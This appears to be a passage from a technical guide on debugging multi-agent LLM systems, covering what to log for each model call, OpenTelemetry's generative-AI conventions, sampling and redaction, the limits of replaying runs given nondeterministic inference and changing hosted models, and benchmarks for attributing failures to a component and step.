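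Results from two models weaken this conclusion. DeepSeek-V3 performed almost as well without validation. DeepSeek-R1 had some of the worst results, but this was because it produced malformed tool calls. It did so in 349 runs without the reproduction phase, and in 413 runs when the researchers merely added a harmless summary at the end. Almost any change to the plan seems to have disrupted DeepSeek-R1's tool use, so its failures are weak evidence about the quality of plans.

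A sensible plan could also lead a model astray. Each model reliably solved between 4 and 16 problems without the plan that it failed with it. In those cases the models had followed the instruction to reproduce the bug, written an incorrect test, and then patched the code again and again to satisfy it. (The researchers suspect that the models had seen some of the solutions in training.)

These results matter to a developer who compares a log with a plan. With two of the models, successful runs followed the plan significantly more closely than failed runs, but there was no clear relationship with the other two. A departure from the plan may be a mistake, or the executor may be working around a bad instruction. A correct plan can also lose its influence as error messages and file contents fill the context, so a developer who confirms that the executor received the right plan at step 1 can't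 assume that it was still guiding the model at step 40. Repeating the plan every five steps raised the success rate of all four models.

### One writer, several advisers

Ten months after advising against multi-agent systems, Yan reported in *Multi-Agents* (2026) that Cognition had deployed some that worked. In all of them, several agents may contribute information or advice, but only one changes the work. Yan still regards open networks of agents negotiating with one another as mostly a distraction.

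A separate agent reviews the code that Devin writes and finds an average of two bugs in each proposed change, about 58% of them severe. Review works best when the two agents share no context beforehand, which is the opposite of what Yan's first essay recommended. A fresh reviewer doesn't have hours of commands and error messages in its context, and it can question a user's bad instruction that the coding agent simply accepted. Devin, which knows what the user asked for, then decides which findings to act on. These are the company's figures for its own product, and they include no comparison with a single agent checking its own work.

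Another arrangement lets a cheap model consult a stronger one. Results were disappointing when the cheap model was Cognition's SWE-1.5, which was too weak to judge when it needed help or what to ask. When both models were strong (Claude and GPT), the arrangement improved results on the hardest problems. Deciding what to tell the adviser was difficult, so Cognition usually gives it a copy of the entire context.

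Stronger models have made some handovers more reliable. Yan says they are better at accounting for their own context limits and condensing information for a collaborator. But when one Devin manages others, it still tends to give overly detailed instructions about code it has little context on, and to write as if the others had information they never received. Workers don't pass on discoveries that other workers need unless Cognition's engineers arrange for it. Cemri and colleagues had predicted something like this. In a passage quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), they argued that better base models "will be insufficient to address the full taxonomy". Much of their data came from GPT-4o, though, so MAST's percentages are weak evidence of how often today's systems fail in each way.

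On this evidence, splitting suits tasks whose parts can be finished without knowing each other's choices, such as searching many sources or reviewing completed code. It works better when the handover includes the original task as well as the subtask, and when the result has an agreed form. It is a poor choice when several components must make compatible decisions about the same piece of work, as the two Flappy Bird workers had to. Having a single component write all the code also helps with debugging, because a developer who finds a wrong line knows which component wrote it and can look in that component's context for the advice that led to it.

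## What must be logged about each model call?

A developer can judge a component by its own input only if the log contains that input, and some logs don't. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, examined 184 failed multi-agent runs whose logs held only each component's output. They concluded that a developer could not reliably attribute the failure in at least 21% of these runs. They reran the original system for one of the unclear cases to recover the missing inputs, which resolved most of the ambiguity.

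### A record of the planner call

In the hotel example, the planner chose a room at 170 euros because memory had supplied a limit of 180. A useful record of that model call might look like this:

| Field | Entry for the planner call | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Run, step and parent | Run 2291, step 5; parent: orchestrator, step 4 | Which component requested this call? |
| Time | 14 September, 09:12:31 to 09:12:36 | Which travel policy was in force? |
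| Configuration | Planner prompt version 14; harness version 3.2 | Which instructions and code were running? |
| Model and settings | Name requested, name returned, temperature 0.2, maximum output 2,000 tokens | Has the model or its setup changed since the last good run? |
| Context | Full text, including "Maximum 180 euros a night" (from step 2) and 20 rooms (from step 3) | What did the planner have to work with? |
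| Tool definitions | One tool, for proposing a room | What could the planner do? |
| Output | Full text, proposing the room at 170 euros; ended normally | What did the planner decide, and did it finish? |

The memory read at step 2 and the room search at step 3 need their own records. The planner's record refers to them by step number, so a developer who doubts the figure of 180 knows which records to check.

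### The exact context and the full output

The log must contain the exact context that the harness sent to the model. The prompt template alone is not enough, because it omits the values filled in for each run. For example, the template "Choose a room below {limit} euros" is the same whether the run received a limit of 150 or 180. Filling in the values before logging helps, but the log will still miss anything the harness does afterwards, such as dropping old messages to fit the context window.

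The order of the messages is part of the context too. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for recording what software does. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires the record to list messages in the order the model received them. Tool definitions also belong in the record because a faulty definition can cause a failure even when everything else works. If the search tool can filter by price but its definition doesn't mention the filter, the model that calls the tool is unlikely to request a filtered list.

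The log should contain the model's raw output, not just the parts the harness extracts. Suppose the planner writes "Room at 170 euros, subject to approval" and the harness keeps only the room and the price. A log of the extracted fields makes it look as if the planner left out the need for approval. The log should also record why the model stopped. OpenTelemetry has a field for this, with values such as "stop" for a normal ending and "length" for an output that reached the maximum length. Without the stop reason, a plan missing its last two steps could be either a bad plan or a good one cut short because the harness set the maximum too low.

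### Tool results, memory and summaries

The log must contain both the raw result of each tool call and the text the harness inserts into the model's context, because the two can differ. If the room search returns 200 rooms and the harness inserts only the first 20, the planner can't choose a cheaper room at position 35. The fault is in the harness, since the tool worked and the planner chose sensibly from the rooms it had. A developer can see this only by comparing the raw result with the inserted text.

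OpenTelemetry's format records the raw result with the tool execution and the inserted text among the input messages of the next model call. Both places can include an identifier for the tool call, so a program can match the two and compare them. The raw-result field is only for successful executions. When a tool fails, the standard fields include an error type such as "timeout", and the developer has to look in the next call's input messages for whatever message the harness passed to the model.

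For each memory read, the log must record the query, the items returned and the version of each item. OpenTelemetry suggests recording at least an identifier and a relevance score for each retrieved document. An identifier alone is weak evidence if someone can edit the document later, because the developer may then look up text that the agent never received. With versions, the developer can tell whether the 180-euro limit in the hotel example was wrong from the start or became outdated. If memory returned a version written on 2 March and the company lowered the limit from 180 to 150 euros on 1 June, the entry was correct when it was stored.

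Logging memory writes matters as much as logging reads, as LangChain's *AI Agent Observability* notes. A wrong value may come from a run that finished weeks earlier. Each stored item should therefore include the run and step that wrote it. Without this information, a developer can trace an error to the memory read but no further back.

When the harness replaces old history with a summary, the log needs the summary, the original messages and the range of steps that the summary replaced. If a model wrote the summary, that model call needs its own record. Suppose the user says at step 3 that the traveller uses a wheelchair, the harness summarises the history at step 25, and the planner picks a hotel without a lift at step 30. The planner's context doesn't mention the wheelchair, so the planner made no mistake given its input. Comparing the original messages with the summary shows that the summary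 left out the wheelchair.

### Versions, times and links

The model name in a request can differ from the name of the model that answers. OpenTelemetry has separate fields for the two, and its example pairs a request for "gpt-4" with a response from "gpt-4-0613", a dated version. If the provider moves the general name to a newer version, an agent's behaviour can change without any change to its code. The logged provider name can also be wrong, because several companies accept requests in OpenAI's format and some pass them on to other providers' models. OpenTelemetry therefore treats the provider field as the logging software's best guess.

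A call's settings include the temperature, which controls how much the output varies between calls, and the maximum output length. Some providers also accept a seed, a number that makes the same output more likely when a developer repeats the request. The configuration of the rest of the agent includes the prompt versions, the routing rules, the retrieval policy, each component's permissions and the length at which the harness summarises history. A version number in the log is enough only if the developer can still obtain that version, so Chen and colleagues kept the runnable code and configuration alongside each trace.

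Their traces number the steps in a single global order, which works because only one component acts at a time in their formulation. It doesn't work for an agent that starts five workers at once. Steps 12 and 13 may then belong to different workers, so their order doesn't show that one led to the other. Timestamps have the same weakness, and clocks on different machines may also disagree. If each step records a parent identifier, which names the step that started it, the developer can separate the workers' steps.

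A parent identifier shows which step made the call but not where the information in its context came from. In the planner record above, the orchestrator called the planner, but the limit came from memory and the rooms came from the search tool. The harness should therefore label each piece of context with the step that produced it, as that record does for the limit and the rooms.

Some failures also span several runs. LangChain describes a support agent that identifies the customer's problem in the first turn of a conversation, retrieves the right policy in the second and misapplies it in the third. If each turn produces its own trace, a shared conversation identifier lets the developer read the traces together.

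### Where to capture the record

A developer can record a model call inside the component that makes it, or in a program between the harness and the model. Logging inside a component records what its author chose to report. The planner's author might log "price checked against limit", for example, which omits the limit itself. Even a careful author can log the context before another function shortens it, so the log contains text that the model never received.

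A program between the harness and the model, often called middleware, receives the finished request. Chen and colleagues used middleware to intercept every model request and response, and the tool interactions that followed, without changing the agents' code. They collected 380 runs this way from three differently built systems, including the single-loop SWE-agent. Instrumenting each system from the inside would have required finding every place where its code calls a model.

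Middleware also misses some information. A gateway is a kind of middleware that many applications can share. Wang (2026), writing for the gateway vendor TrueFoundry, says in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that a gateway can record the requested and actual model, the time taken, the tokens used and any provider error. It can't record planning, retrieval or tool use inside the application, or model calls that bypass it. It also handles the context as finished text, so it can record "180 euros" but not the memory item that the figure came from.

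Unlike Codex, some applications leave the conversation history on the provider's servers and send only the new message with a conversation identifier. Middleware then captures the new message but not the context. The developer has to rebuild the history from earlier requests and can't be sure that the provider passed all of it to the model.

Logging in both places is safest, with middleware capturing the model calls and the harness recording memory, tools and the source of each piece of context. Using the same step identifiers in both logs also makes it possible to check one against the other. If the harness log has 40 model calls and the middleware log has 38, either two calls bypassed the middleware or one of the logs is wrong.

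### OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI

If every framework uses its own field names, a developer needs a different tool for each framework. OpenTelemetry's conventions are the main attempt to standardize these names. Their basic record is the span, which covers one operation from start to finish. Each span has an identifier, a parent identifier and the identifier of the trace it belongs to. Conventional tracing had spans for web requests and database queries, but none for invoking an agent (Greptime, 2026).

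The generative AI conventions add spans for agent invocations, model calls, tool executions and retrievals. The hotel run might produce this tree, in which the indented spans are children of the span above them:

```
invoke_agent hotel-booker
    chat (orchestrator)            step 1
    retrieval travel-policy        step 2
    execute_tool search_rooms      step 3
    chat (orchestrator)            step 4
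    invoke_agent planner
        chat (planner)             step 5
    execute_tool book_room         step 6
```

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines fields on an agent-invocation span for the agent's name, identifier and version, and for the conversation. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows a tree of spans for VS Code Copilot, a coding assistant, in which the model calls and tool executions are all children of one agent invocation. A tool execution's parent is therefore the agent invocation, not the model call that requested the tool. To find the request, a developer has to match the tool-call identifier with the one in the model's output, so the log has to include that output.

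By default, it isn't. The conventions assign each field of a model-call span a level:

| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| Required | Type of operation, provider |
| Required under certain conditions | Requested model, error type, conversation identifier, seed |
| Recommended | Model that answered, temperature, maximum output, reason for stopping, token counts |
| Opt-in | Instructions, input messages, output messages, tool definitions |

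All of the call's text is in the opt-in row, and tool arguments and results are also opt-in. OpenTelemetry advises logging software not to capture instructions, inputs or outputs by default, because they are often large and may contain sensitive data. In VS Code Copilot, for example, a developer has to change a setting to record prompts and tool arguments. With the default settings, the hotel planner's record would show which model it called, that the call used 1,400 tokens, and that it stopped normally after five seconds. That is enough to find a slow or failing call, but the record wouldn't contain the figure of 180.

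Coverage also depends on the product. According to OpenTelemetry, VS Code Copilot produces traces, Codex exports log events and metrics, and Claude Code exports log events and metrics, plus traces in beta. Log events can contain the same facts as spans, but without parent links the developer has to reconstruct the tree. Application code often runs tools directly, and automatic recording may miss those calls, so OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add spans for them by hand.

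The conventions are still unfinished. OpenTelemetry marks them as "Development", and in June 2026 it moved them to a separate repository so that they could change on their own schedule. Wang found no official release there as of 21 August 2026, although the drafts had grown to cover planning and memory operations. Logging libraries that already use version 1.36 or earlier are supposed to keep using it until the user asks for the newer one, so two agents with up-to-date libraries can record the same fact under different names. For example, "gen_ai.system" became "gen_ai.provider.name", and a search for one won't find records that use the other. Wang recommends treating the field names as a versioned interface and testing it whenever a library changes.

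LangChain, which sells a tracing product, reports that 89% of organisations in its survey had some form of observability for their agents and 62% had detailed tracing of individual steps. Those figures don't measure how many stored the messages. With OpenTelemetry's default settings, an organisation could trace every step without recording what any component received.

### Reasoning that the log can't contain

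Many models generate reasoning text before their answer. Depending on the provider and the model, the response may include this text in full, a summary of it, an encrypted block or only a token count. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can save everything it generates. With a hosted model, neither middleware nor the harness can record text that the provider doesn't return.

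OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* has a field for the number of tokens the model used for reasoning. The count can show that the planner generated 3,000 tokens of reasoning about a simple choice, but not what that reasoning was. LangChain advertises that its traces reveal an agent's "internal monologue", but they can reveal only the part that the provider sends back. Wang writes that spans for planning and tool use can show what an agent did but don't expose the model's private reasoning.

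The log should keep whatever the model call returned, unchanged, and label it as full text, a summary or an encrypted block. A summary can omit a sentence in which the planner misread a limit, so a reader who takes it for the full text may wrongly conclude that no such sentence existed. Encrypted blocks are worth storing even though the developer can't read them, because the harness may send them back to the model in later calls, as Codex does after compaction. Without them, the log's record of the context for those calls is incomplete.

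Even the full reasoning text would not always explain an agent's action, because agents sometimes act against their own stated reasoning, as Cemri and colleagues found. For debugging, it often helps more to have the planner return the facts it used in fixed fields, such as "limit: 180" and "source: step 2". A program can compare those fields with the recorded context even if the provider withholds the model's reasoning.

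### Storing shared text once

Recording the full context of every call sounds expensive because each call repeats most of the one before. Suppose a run has $n$ model calls, the first context has $b$ tokens, and each step adds $g$ tokens. The total input is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\bigl(b+(t-1)g\bigr) = nb + g\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

If a run makes 40 calls, and its context starts at 5,000 tokens and grows by 1,000 tokens a step, the contexts total 200,000 + 780,000 = 980,000 tokens. Nearly all of this is repetition, because each context contains all the earlier ones. The last context has 44,000 tokens, so with the output of the final step the run holds about 45,000 distinct tokens. At roughly four characters a token, 10,000 such runs a day would need about 39 gigabytes to store every context in full, or 1.8 gigabytes to store each piece of text once, a difference of about 22 times.

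The harness can store each message only once by saving it under a hash, a short fingerprint of its contents. It then records each context as an ordered list of hashes. To rebuild the context of call 30, a developer looks up the messages on its list and joins them in order. If the harness later replaces old history with a summary, the new list contains the summary's hash, and the original messages stay in the store.

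Small changes can undo the storage savings. If the harness writes the current time into the 5,000-token base, the base has a new hash on every call, and the store keeps 40 nearly identical copies. Storing the line with the time separately avoids this.

OpenTelemetry recommends a similar division for production systems, with the messages in external storage and references to them on the spans. This also avoids the limits that many monitoring systems place on the size of a single field, which can cut off the end of a long context. But the conventions for model-call spans don't yet define a common format for the references, so another company's viewer may not be able to open the stored text. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* describes another opt-in method, an event that stores inputs and outputs independently of the trace.

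### What sampling and redaction remove

Companies with many runs often record only a sample of them. The simplest method is to decide at the start of each run whether to record it, before anyone can tell if it will fail. Suppose an agent has 10,000 runs a day, 10 of them fail, and the company records a random 10%. It records one failed run a day on average, and none on about a third of days. If an employee complains about a booking, there is a 90% chance that the run that made it wasn't recorded.

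Deciding after the run ends works better, because the harness can then keep every run that reported an error. But the hotel agent returned a normal confirmation instead of an error, and the company might not notice the extra 20 euros until it checks the expenses. A sampling rule that keeps failures therefore works only if someone or something detects the failure in time. Companies should also keep some successful runs, since developers often find a fault by comparing a bad run with a good one.

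OpenTelemetry's design can let a company sample its timing data and still keep the messages of every run, provided it is willing and allowed to store them. A logging library may let the developer attach a function that uploads the messages of each call, and the library should run this function even for spans that the sampling rule discards. The function also receives the span, so it can save the step's identifiers with the text.

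The second condition is often harder to meet. A hotel booking includes the traveller's name, dates and perhaps a passport number. Wang describes a TrueFoundry option that removes the request and response text from exported records while keeping token counts, times and model names. This protects the traveller but also removes the limit, the list of rooms and the planner's choice. Masking every number would hide the passport number, but it would also hide the 180.

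More selective redaction keeps more of the evidence. The harness can replace the traveller's name with the same code, such as PERSON-1, wherever it appears, and leave prices and limits unchanged. A developer can still see whether the agent confused two travellers. But if the booking failed because the hotel's system rejected an accented letter in the name, the redacted log won't show the cause. The log should mark each replacement so that nobody mistakes the redacted text for what the model received.

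Another option is to store the full text separately and restrict who can open it. Operations staff can then see that a call failed and how long it took, while a smaller group can read the messages when necessary for an investigation. Wang advises companies to decide, before they turn on content capture, which environments may record content, what to filter out, how long to keep it and who may retrieve it.

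Logs should be kept long enough for failures to surface. If the company deletes messages after a week and reviews expenses once a month, the messages behind most overpriced bookings will be gone before anyone looks for them. Legal duties may set a minimum or maximum period, but within those bounds the company can keep a few non-personal facts for longer than the full messages. For the hotel run, the limit the planner received, the memory item's version and the room price would be enough to trace the overcharge to memory.

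## Can a logged run be replayed?

The log of the hotel run shows that the planner chose a room at 170 euros after receiving a limit of 180. It doesn't show whether the planner would have stayed within a limit of 150, or whether a repaired harness would handle the same outputs correctly. To find out, the developer has to run at least part of the agent again. People call several ways of doing this "replay", and a method that works for one purpose can be useless for another.

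### Playback, exact re-execution and repeated reruns

In playback, the harness runs again but receives recorded outputs instead of calling the model and the tools. Playback takes little compute because no model runs, and it is safe because no tool acts, so it can't book a second room. It can show what the harness did with those outputs, such as whether it cut the list of rooms short, and whether a new version of the harness still does. But it can't show how the planner would respond to a corrected limit, because the planner's answer comes from the recording.

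In exact re-execution, the developer restores the agent's state at some step and runs everything after it live, expecting the same results. If an unchanged run repeats exactly, the developer can change one thing and attribute any difference to that change. The method fails if the restored state lacks anything that affected the original run. Even when it works, it reproduces only one path, so it doesn't show how often the agent fails.

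A developer can estimate an agent's failure rate by running it many times on the same task, or from the same saved state, and comparing the proportions of different outcomes. These reruns can't establish what happened in the original run, and they can easily miss a rare failure. If an agent fails 5% of the time, 20 reruns have a 36% chance of containing no failure ($0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$). The developer needs 59 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

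Model calls make it hard for a replay to match the logged run exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that anyone who draws conclusions from a replay should state whether they need an exact match or only the same distribution of outcomes, and then measure whether they have it.

### Why the same model call can return different text

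A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the serving software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable token, so identical requests ought to produce identical text.

A model often gives different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature 0. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab reports sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model. This produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 went on to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

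The differences start with rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1230, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1230 + 4, it gets 1234, which it rounds to 1230, and adding the other 4 gives 1230 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1230 + 8 = 1238, which it rounds to 1240. Graphics processors (GPUs) keep more digits, but the order of additions still affects their results.

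According to Thinking Machines Lab, the standard calculations for generating text don't depend on which GPU core finishes first. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one GPU gave identical results every time. For ordinary text generation, the lab therefore rejects the common explanation that replays differ because cores finish, and so additions happen, in an unpredictable order.

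The number of requests that the server processes together, known as the batch size, changes between runs. With a large batch, each core can add up the numbers for a different request from start to finish. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software may split one request's sum among several cores and combine the parts at the end. This changes the order of the additions, which very slightly changes the result. If two tokens have almost the same probability, that change can decide which ranks first, and the model then continues from a different token. Users can't control the batch size because it depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment.

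The remedy is to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For attention, the calculation that relates each token to the earlier ones, Thinking Machines Lab split the earlier tokens into pieces of constant size. For example, a history of 1,000 tokens always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With this and similar changes to other calculations, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

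### What serving systems offer

The fix slows the server. In a test on one GPU with a smaller Qwen model, Thinking Machines Lab needed 26 seconds for 1,000 requests with the normal software and 42 seconds with the faster of its two deterministic versions, an increase of about 62%. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported soon afterwards that SGLang, an open-source serving program, had reduced the overhead to about 34%.

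Developers who serve their own models can now turn on a deterministic mode in SGLang or in vLLM, the program that Thinking Machines Lab modified. The mode is off by default in SGLang. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* page labels its version as beta and lists supported hardware and tested models, including DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS-120B. Both modes also work above temperature 0 if the request includes a seed to fix the random choices. Results may still change with a different GPU or software version, so the log needs to record both. For small tests, a simpler option is to process one request at a time on a local machine. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) notes that a local model with a fixed seed then replays exactly, because no other requests share its batch.

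Companies that sell access to hosted models promise much less. When OpenAI introduced a seed setting in 2023, it promised only a "best effort" at repeatable sampling and added a fingerprint to each response so that customers could notice changes to its servers. Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, warns that responses can vary even when the seed and fingerprint match, and that longer outputs tend to vary more.

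Some newer models offer fewer controls. OpenAI's *Changelog* states that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, doesn't accept a custom temperature and can call tools only through the company's Responses interface. A user reports in a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, that this interface has no seed setting. If that is right, a developer whose agent uses tools with Astra can set neither the temperature nor the seed.

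Pakhomov and Nijkamp resent requests to a hosted model, byte for byte and with the same seed, at temperature 1. None of the four answers they could compare matched the original. On a server they controlled, all 34 calls matched. The hosted result rests on only four comparisons, and an intermediary that forwarded the requests may have dropped the seed.

### Hosted models change and disappear

A hosted model can also change between the original run and the replay. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna encoded images, without changing the model names, and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. An agent that misread a screenshot on 24 September might therefore read it correctly two days later from an identical context. Some model names are intended to refer to different models over time. OpenAI pointed "chat-latest" to a newer model on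 7 October and again on 24 November.

A dated model name avoids that kind of change, but only until the company retires the model. OpenAI has scheduled gpt-5-2025-08-07 and o3-2025-04-16 to shut down on 11 December 2026. It normally gives at least six months' notice for generally available models, but may give only about two weeks for preview models. Some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep using a retired model. Everyone else can only play back its recorded outputs. A developer who uses an open-weight model can keep a copy of the weights and run the model again later.

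The interface around a model can also affect a replay. In GPT-6.2, OpenAI changed how it preserves the model's reasoning when a developer edits the beginning of a conversation. So a developer who corrects the 180-euro limit in an old conversation and continues from there needs to check how much of the earlier reasoning the model still receives.

### Websites that change and tools that act

Even a deterministic model will produce different text if a tool returns something new. If the developer reruns the hotel search a week later, some rooms will have sold out and some prices changed. If the planner now picks a room at 140 euros, the repair may have worked, or the 170-euro room may have sold out.

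*Replayable Financial Agents*, a 2026 paper on agents for financial work, distinguishes a live rerun from a controlled replay, in which the developer supplies a frozen environment or a set rule for tool responses. The paper notes that a list of saved responses is not enough, because the agent may make a request that was not recorded. For example, if it originally searched for hotels near the station and now searches near the airport, the recording has no matching response. The harness could stop and report the difference, or send the new search to a simulator. It should not return the next saved response, because the agent would then receive station hotels as if they were near the airport.

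Some tool calls have real-world effects. Rerunning the hotel booking charges the company's card again, and cancelling afterwards may incur a fee. Shah uses mock tools and treats real tools with side effects as out of scope. Even with a mock booking tool, the first attempt might take the last room in the simulated hotel, so the next attempt would face a different problem. *Replayable Financial Agents* therefore recommends resetting simulated state between attempts.

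### Recording what comes in from outside

Programmers could replay unpredictable programs long before agents existed. A record-and-replay debugger such as rr saves a program's unpredictable inputs, then runs the same code again with those inputs. Some web software tests similarly use saved server responses instead of a live connection. *Good to Go* (2026) adapts the idea to automate routine tasks. It records an agent's tool calls once, then repeats them with current values and without calling the model. This is useful for producing a weekly report, but a developer investigating last week's report needs the values from that run.

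A replay can reuse an agent's recorded model outputs instead of calling the model again. The rest of the agent is mostly ordinary code, which should do the same thing again when given the same outputs. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) sets out four conditions for rebuilding a run this way up to a chosen step. The task, starting state, code and settings must stay the same. The agent's own code must behave identically when given the same inputs in the same state. The recording must contain every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affected the run. Before the replay returns a saved result, it must check that the new request has the same content and comes at the same point in the run.

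The recording must include scheduling decisions, which are easy to forget. GPT-6 Astra can continue working while several tools run, and the harness returns each result when it is ready. If the room search finished before the policy lookup in the original run, the recording must preserve that order. Compaction also runs in the background by default in OpenAI's hosted Agents service, so the point in the run at which a summary replaces the history may depend on timing. Developers can turn this off.

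A replay that meets the four conditions reproduces the messages, decisions and order of events, but not network delays or the exact timing of threads. If the original run failed because two parts of the program wrote to a file at nearly the same moment, the replay may not reproduce the failure.

Recordings also contain private data. *Chronicle* (2026) describes a replay tool for checking that changes to an agent haven't broken anything. The tool replaces sensitive values with placeholders before saving the recording and keeps the structure that the tests rely on. The harness must apply the same replacements to new requests before comparing them with the recording, or a request containing a real name won't match the recorded one containing PERSON-1.

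### What a checkpoint leaves out

A checkpoint is a saved state from which a program can continue. LangGraph, a framework for building agents as graphs of steps, saves checkpoints and lets developers return to earlier ones. Temporal, a system for long-running programs, rebuilds a program's state by rerunning its code against a recorded history of events.

Restoring a checkpoint of the agent's own data, such as its messages and the next component to run, doesn't undo what the tools did. If the developer returns to the moment before the hotel booking, the hotel still has the booking even though the agent's history no longer shows it. Saving the whole sandbox would also preserve local files and databases, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp write that this now takes few resources. It still can't restore the hotel's computer system to its earlier state.

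Restoring a local database can also fail without warning. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved copies of the databases in AppWorld, a simulated world of apps for testing agents, and later copied the files back. The program kept using a version in its own memory instead and raised no error. The researchers found the mistake only because they compared the restored state with the saved one. Once they cleared the version in memory, all 25 restored copies, from five short tasks, behaved identically. They didn't test AppWorld's own functions for saving and loading.

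Comparing the instructions for rebuilding a state is a weaker check than comparing the states themselves. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined a study by Min and colleagues that rebuilt AppWorld states at 590 points by running the recorded code again. Min and colleagues checked a hash of the task and the code, which confirms that each rebuild used the same task and code but not that it reached the same state.

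### The snapshot experiment

Even a matching hash of the restored state can be misleading, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp showed with their own snapshots of AgentCE-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent uses tools to fill hidden slots in a grid. They replaced the model with a fixed program that had the right answers and made the tool calls, retrying failed ones up to ten times per slot. Any difference between runs therefore came from the environment or the way they restored it.

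The experiment used 24 states, covering six subject areas, tasks with 5 or 21 hidden slots, and snapshots taken one third or two thirds of the way through. The environment made tool calls fail at random, at a rate of 0.05 in one condition and 0.20 in another. The software decided whether a call failed by taking the next number from a pseudo-random stream. A seed fixes the numbers in the stream, but the program also needs its position in the stream to know which number comes next, and the snapshots didn't include that position.

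With random failures turned off, the researchers restored five copies of each state and compared their hashes, and all 144 checks passed. The hashes also revealed all 45 small changes the researchers made on purpose. With random failures turned on and no fixed seed, the five copies still had identical hashes when restored, but then behaved differently from one another in 17 of the 24 states at the lower failure rate and 22 at the higher one.

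The researchers then gave each state its own seed and compared restored copies with the live run:

| Comparison | States that differed, failure rate 0.05 | States that differed, failure rate 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Two fresh runs with the same seed | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Live run and a state rebuilt by replaying the recorded steps | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Five restored copies with one another | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
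| Live run and a restored copy | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Live run and a copy restored with its stream position | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The restored copies agreed with one another but differed from the live run because they all started again at the beginning of the seeded stream of results. Suppose the seed produces *succeed, fail, succeed, succeed, fail*, and the live run has used the first two results when the snapshot is taken. The live run's next three calls succeed, succeed and fail, while each restored copy's next three calls succeed, fail and succeed.

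Differences appeared in 9 and 20 states, or 38% and 83%. If the live run and the copies had used unrelated random numbers, the expected figures would have been about 45% and 84%, so seeding the restored process did little to make it match the live run. Saving the random-number stream's position with the snapshot and restoring it before continuing removed every difference.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp disclose that they chose these as their main figures after seeing the results. The alternative, using the benchmark's single fixed seed for every state, produced differences in 18 and 24 states, so their choice made their case look weaker.

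The final grade was the same in every comparison because the program retried failed calls until they succeeded. A developer who checked only the grades would have concluded that the snapshots replayed perfectly. A real model might respond to a failed call by choosing another tool or giving up, which could change the outcome, but the experiment didn't test this. Agreement for one fixed program also doesn't show that the snapshots now contain everything a real agent might depend on.

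### What to measure before trusting a replay

The developer should first replay the run without changing anything and compare it with the original. In the snapshot experiment, comparing restored copies only with one another would have missed the error. The comparison should cover each model output, tool call and tool result, their order, the final state of files and databases, and the outcome. It also helps to change one field deliberately and confirm that the comparison detects the change, although this test can't show whether the snapshot left something out.

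For model calls, Shah recommends reporting an action-match rate, the share of replayed actions that match the recorded ones. Even when this rate is high, few whole runs may repeat. If each call matches with probability 0.98, independently of the others, a 40-call run matches completely only 45% of the time ($0.98^{40} \approx 0.45$). The rate should count only calls made from the same context as the original. After the first different output, later contexts also differ, so they may be the cause of any later mismatches. In Pakhomov and Nijkamp's test with a hosted model, 52 of 56 calls were made from contexts that already differed from the original, leaving about one usable comparison per run. The position of the first difference is therefore worth reporting alongside the rate.

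If calls to a hosted model don't repeat exactly, the developer can compare failure rates. They run the unchanged agent many times from the restored state and many times through the original route, such as a fresh run from the start, and check whether the two rates agree within a margin chosen beforehand. With 100 runs of each kind and a failure rate near one half, the 95% uncertainty on the difference is about ±14 percentage points ($1.96\sqrt{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5/100} \approx 0.14$). Halving that uncertainty takes four times as many runs.

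## How well can the faulty step be found by reading the log?

Replaying a run costs money, can set off real tools and may not match the original. Reading the log avoids these problems, and it still works after a company has retired the model. Researchers who study how well this works call the task failure attribution. A person or a language model reads the log of a failed run and names the component and step responsible. Researchers call a language model that does this a judge.

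Component accuracy is the share of failures in which the judge identifies the right component, and step accuracy is the share in which it identifies the right step. A component usually acts many times in a run, so a judge can pick the wrong step and still identify the right component.

### Two definitions of the faulty step

Two benchmarks define the right answer differently. Who&When, which *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* introduced in 2025, looks for the step that someone would have had to correct. Suppose a developer replaces the action at step $t$ with a correct one, keeps everything before it, and lets the agent continue from there. If the run now succeeds, step $t$ is a decisive error. A run can contain several of these, and Who&When blames the earliest:

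$$t^* = \min\{t : \text{correcting step } t \text{ turns the failure into a success}\}$$

TraceElephant, the benchmark that Chen and colleagues built from their complete traces, blames the step at which failure becomes inevitable. If $C_t$ is the set of ways in which the run could still continue after step $t$, then

$$t^* = \min\{t : \text{every continuation in } C_t \text{ fails}\}$$

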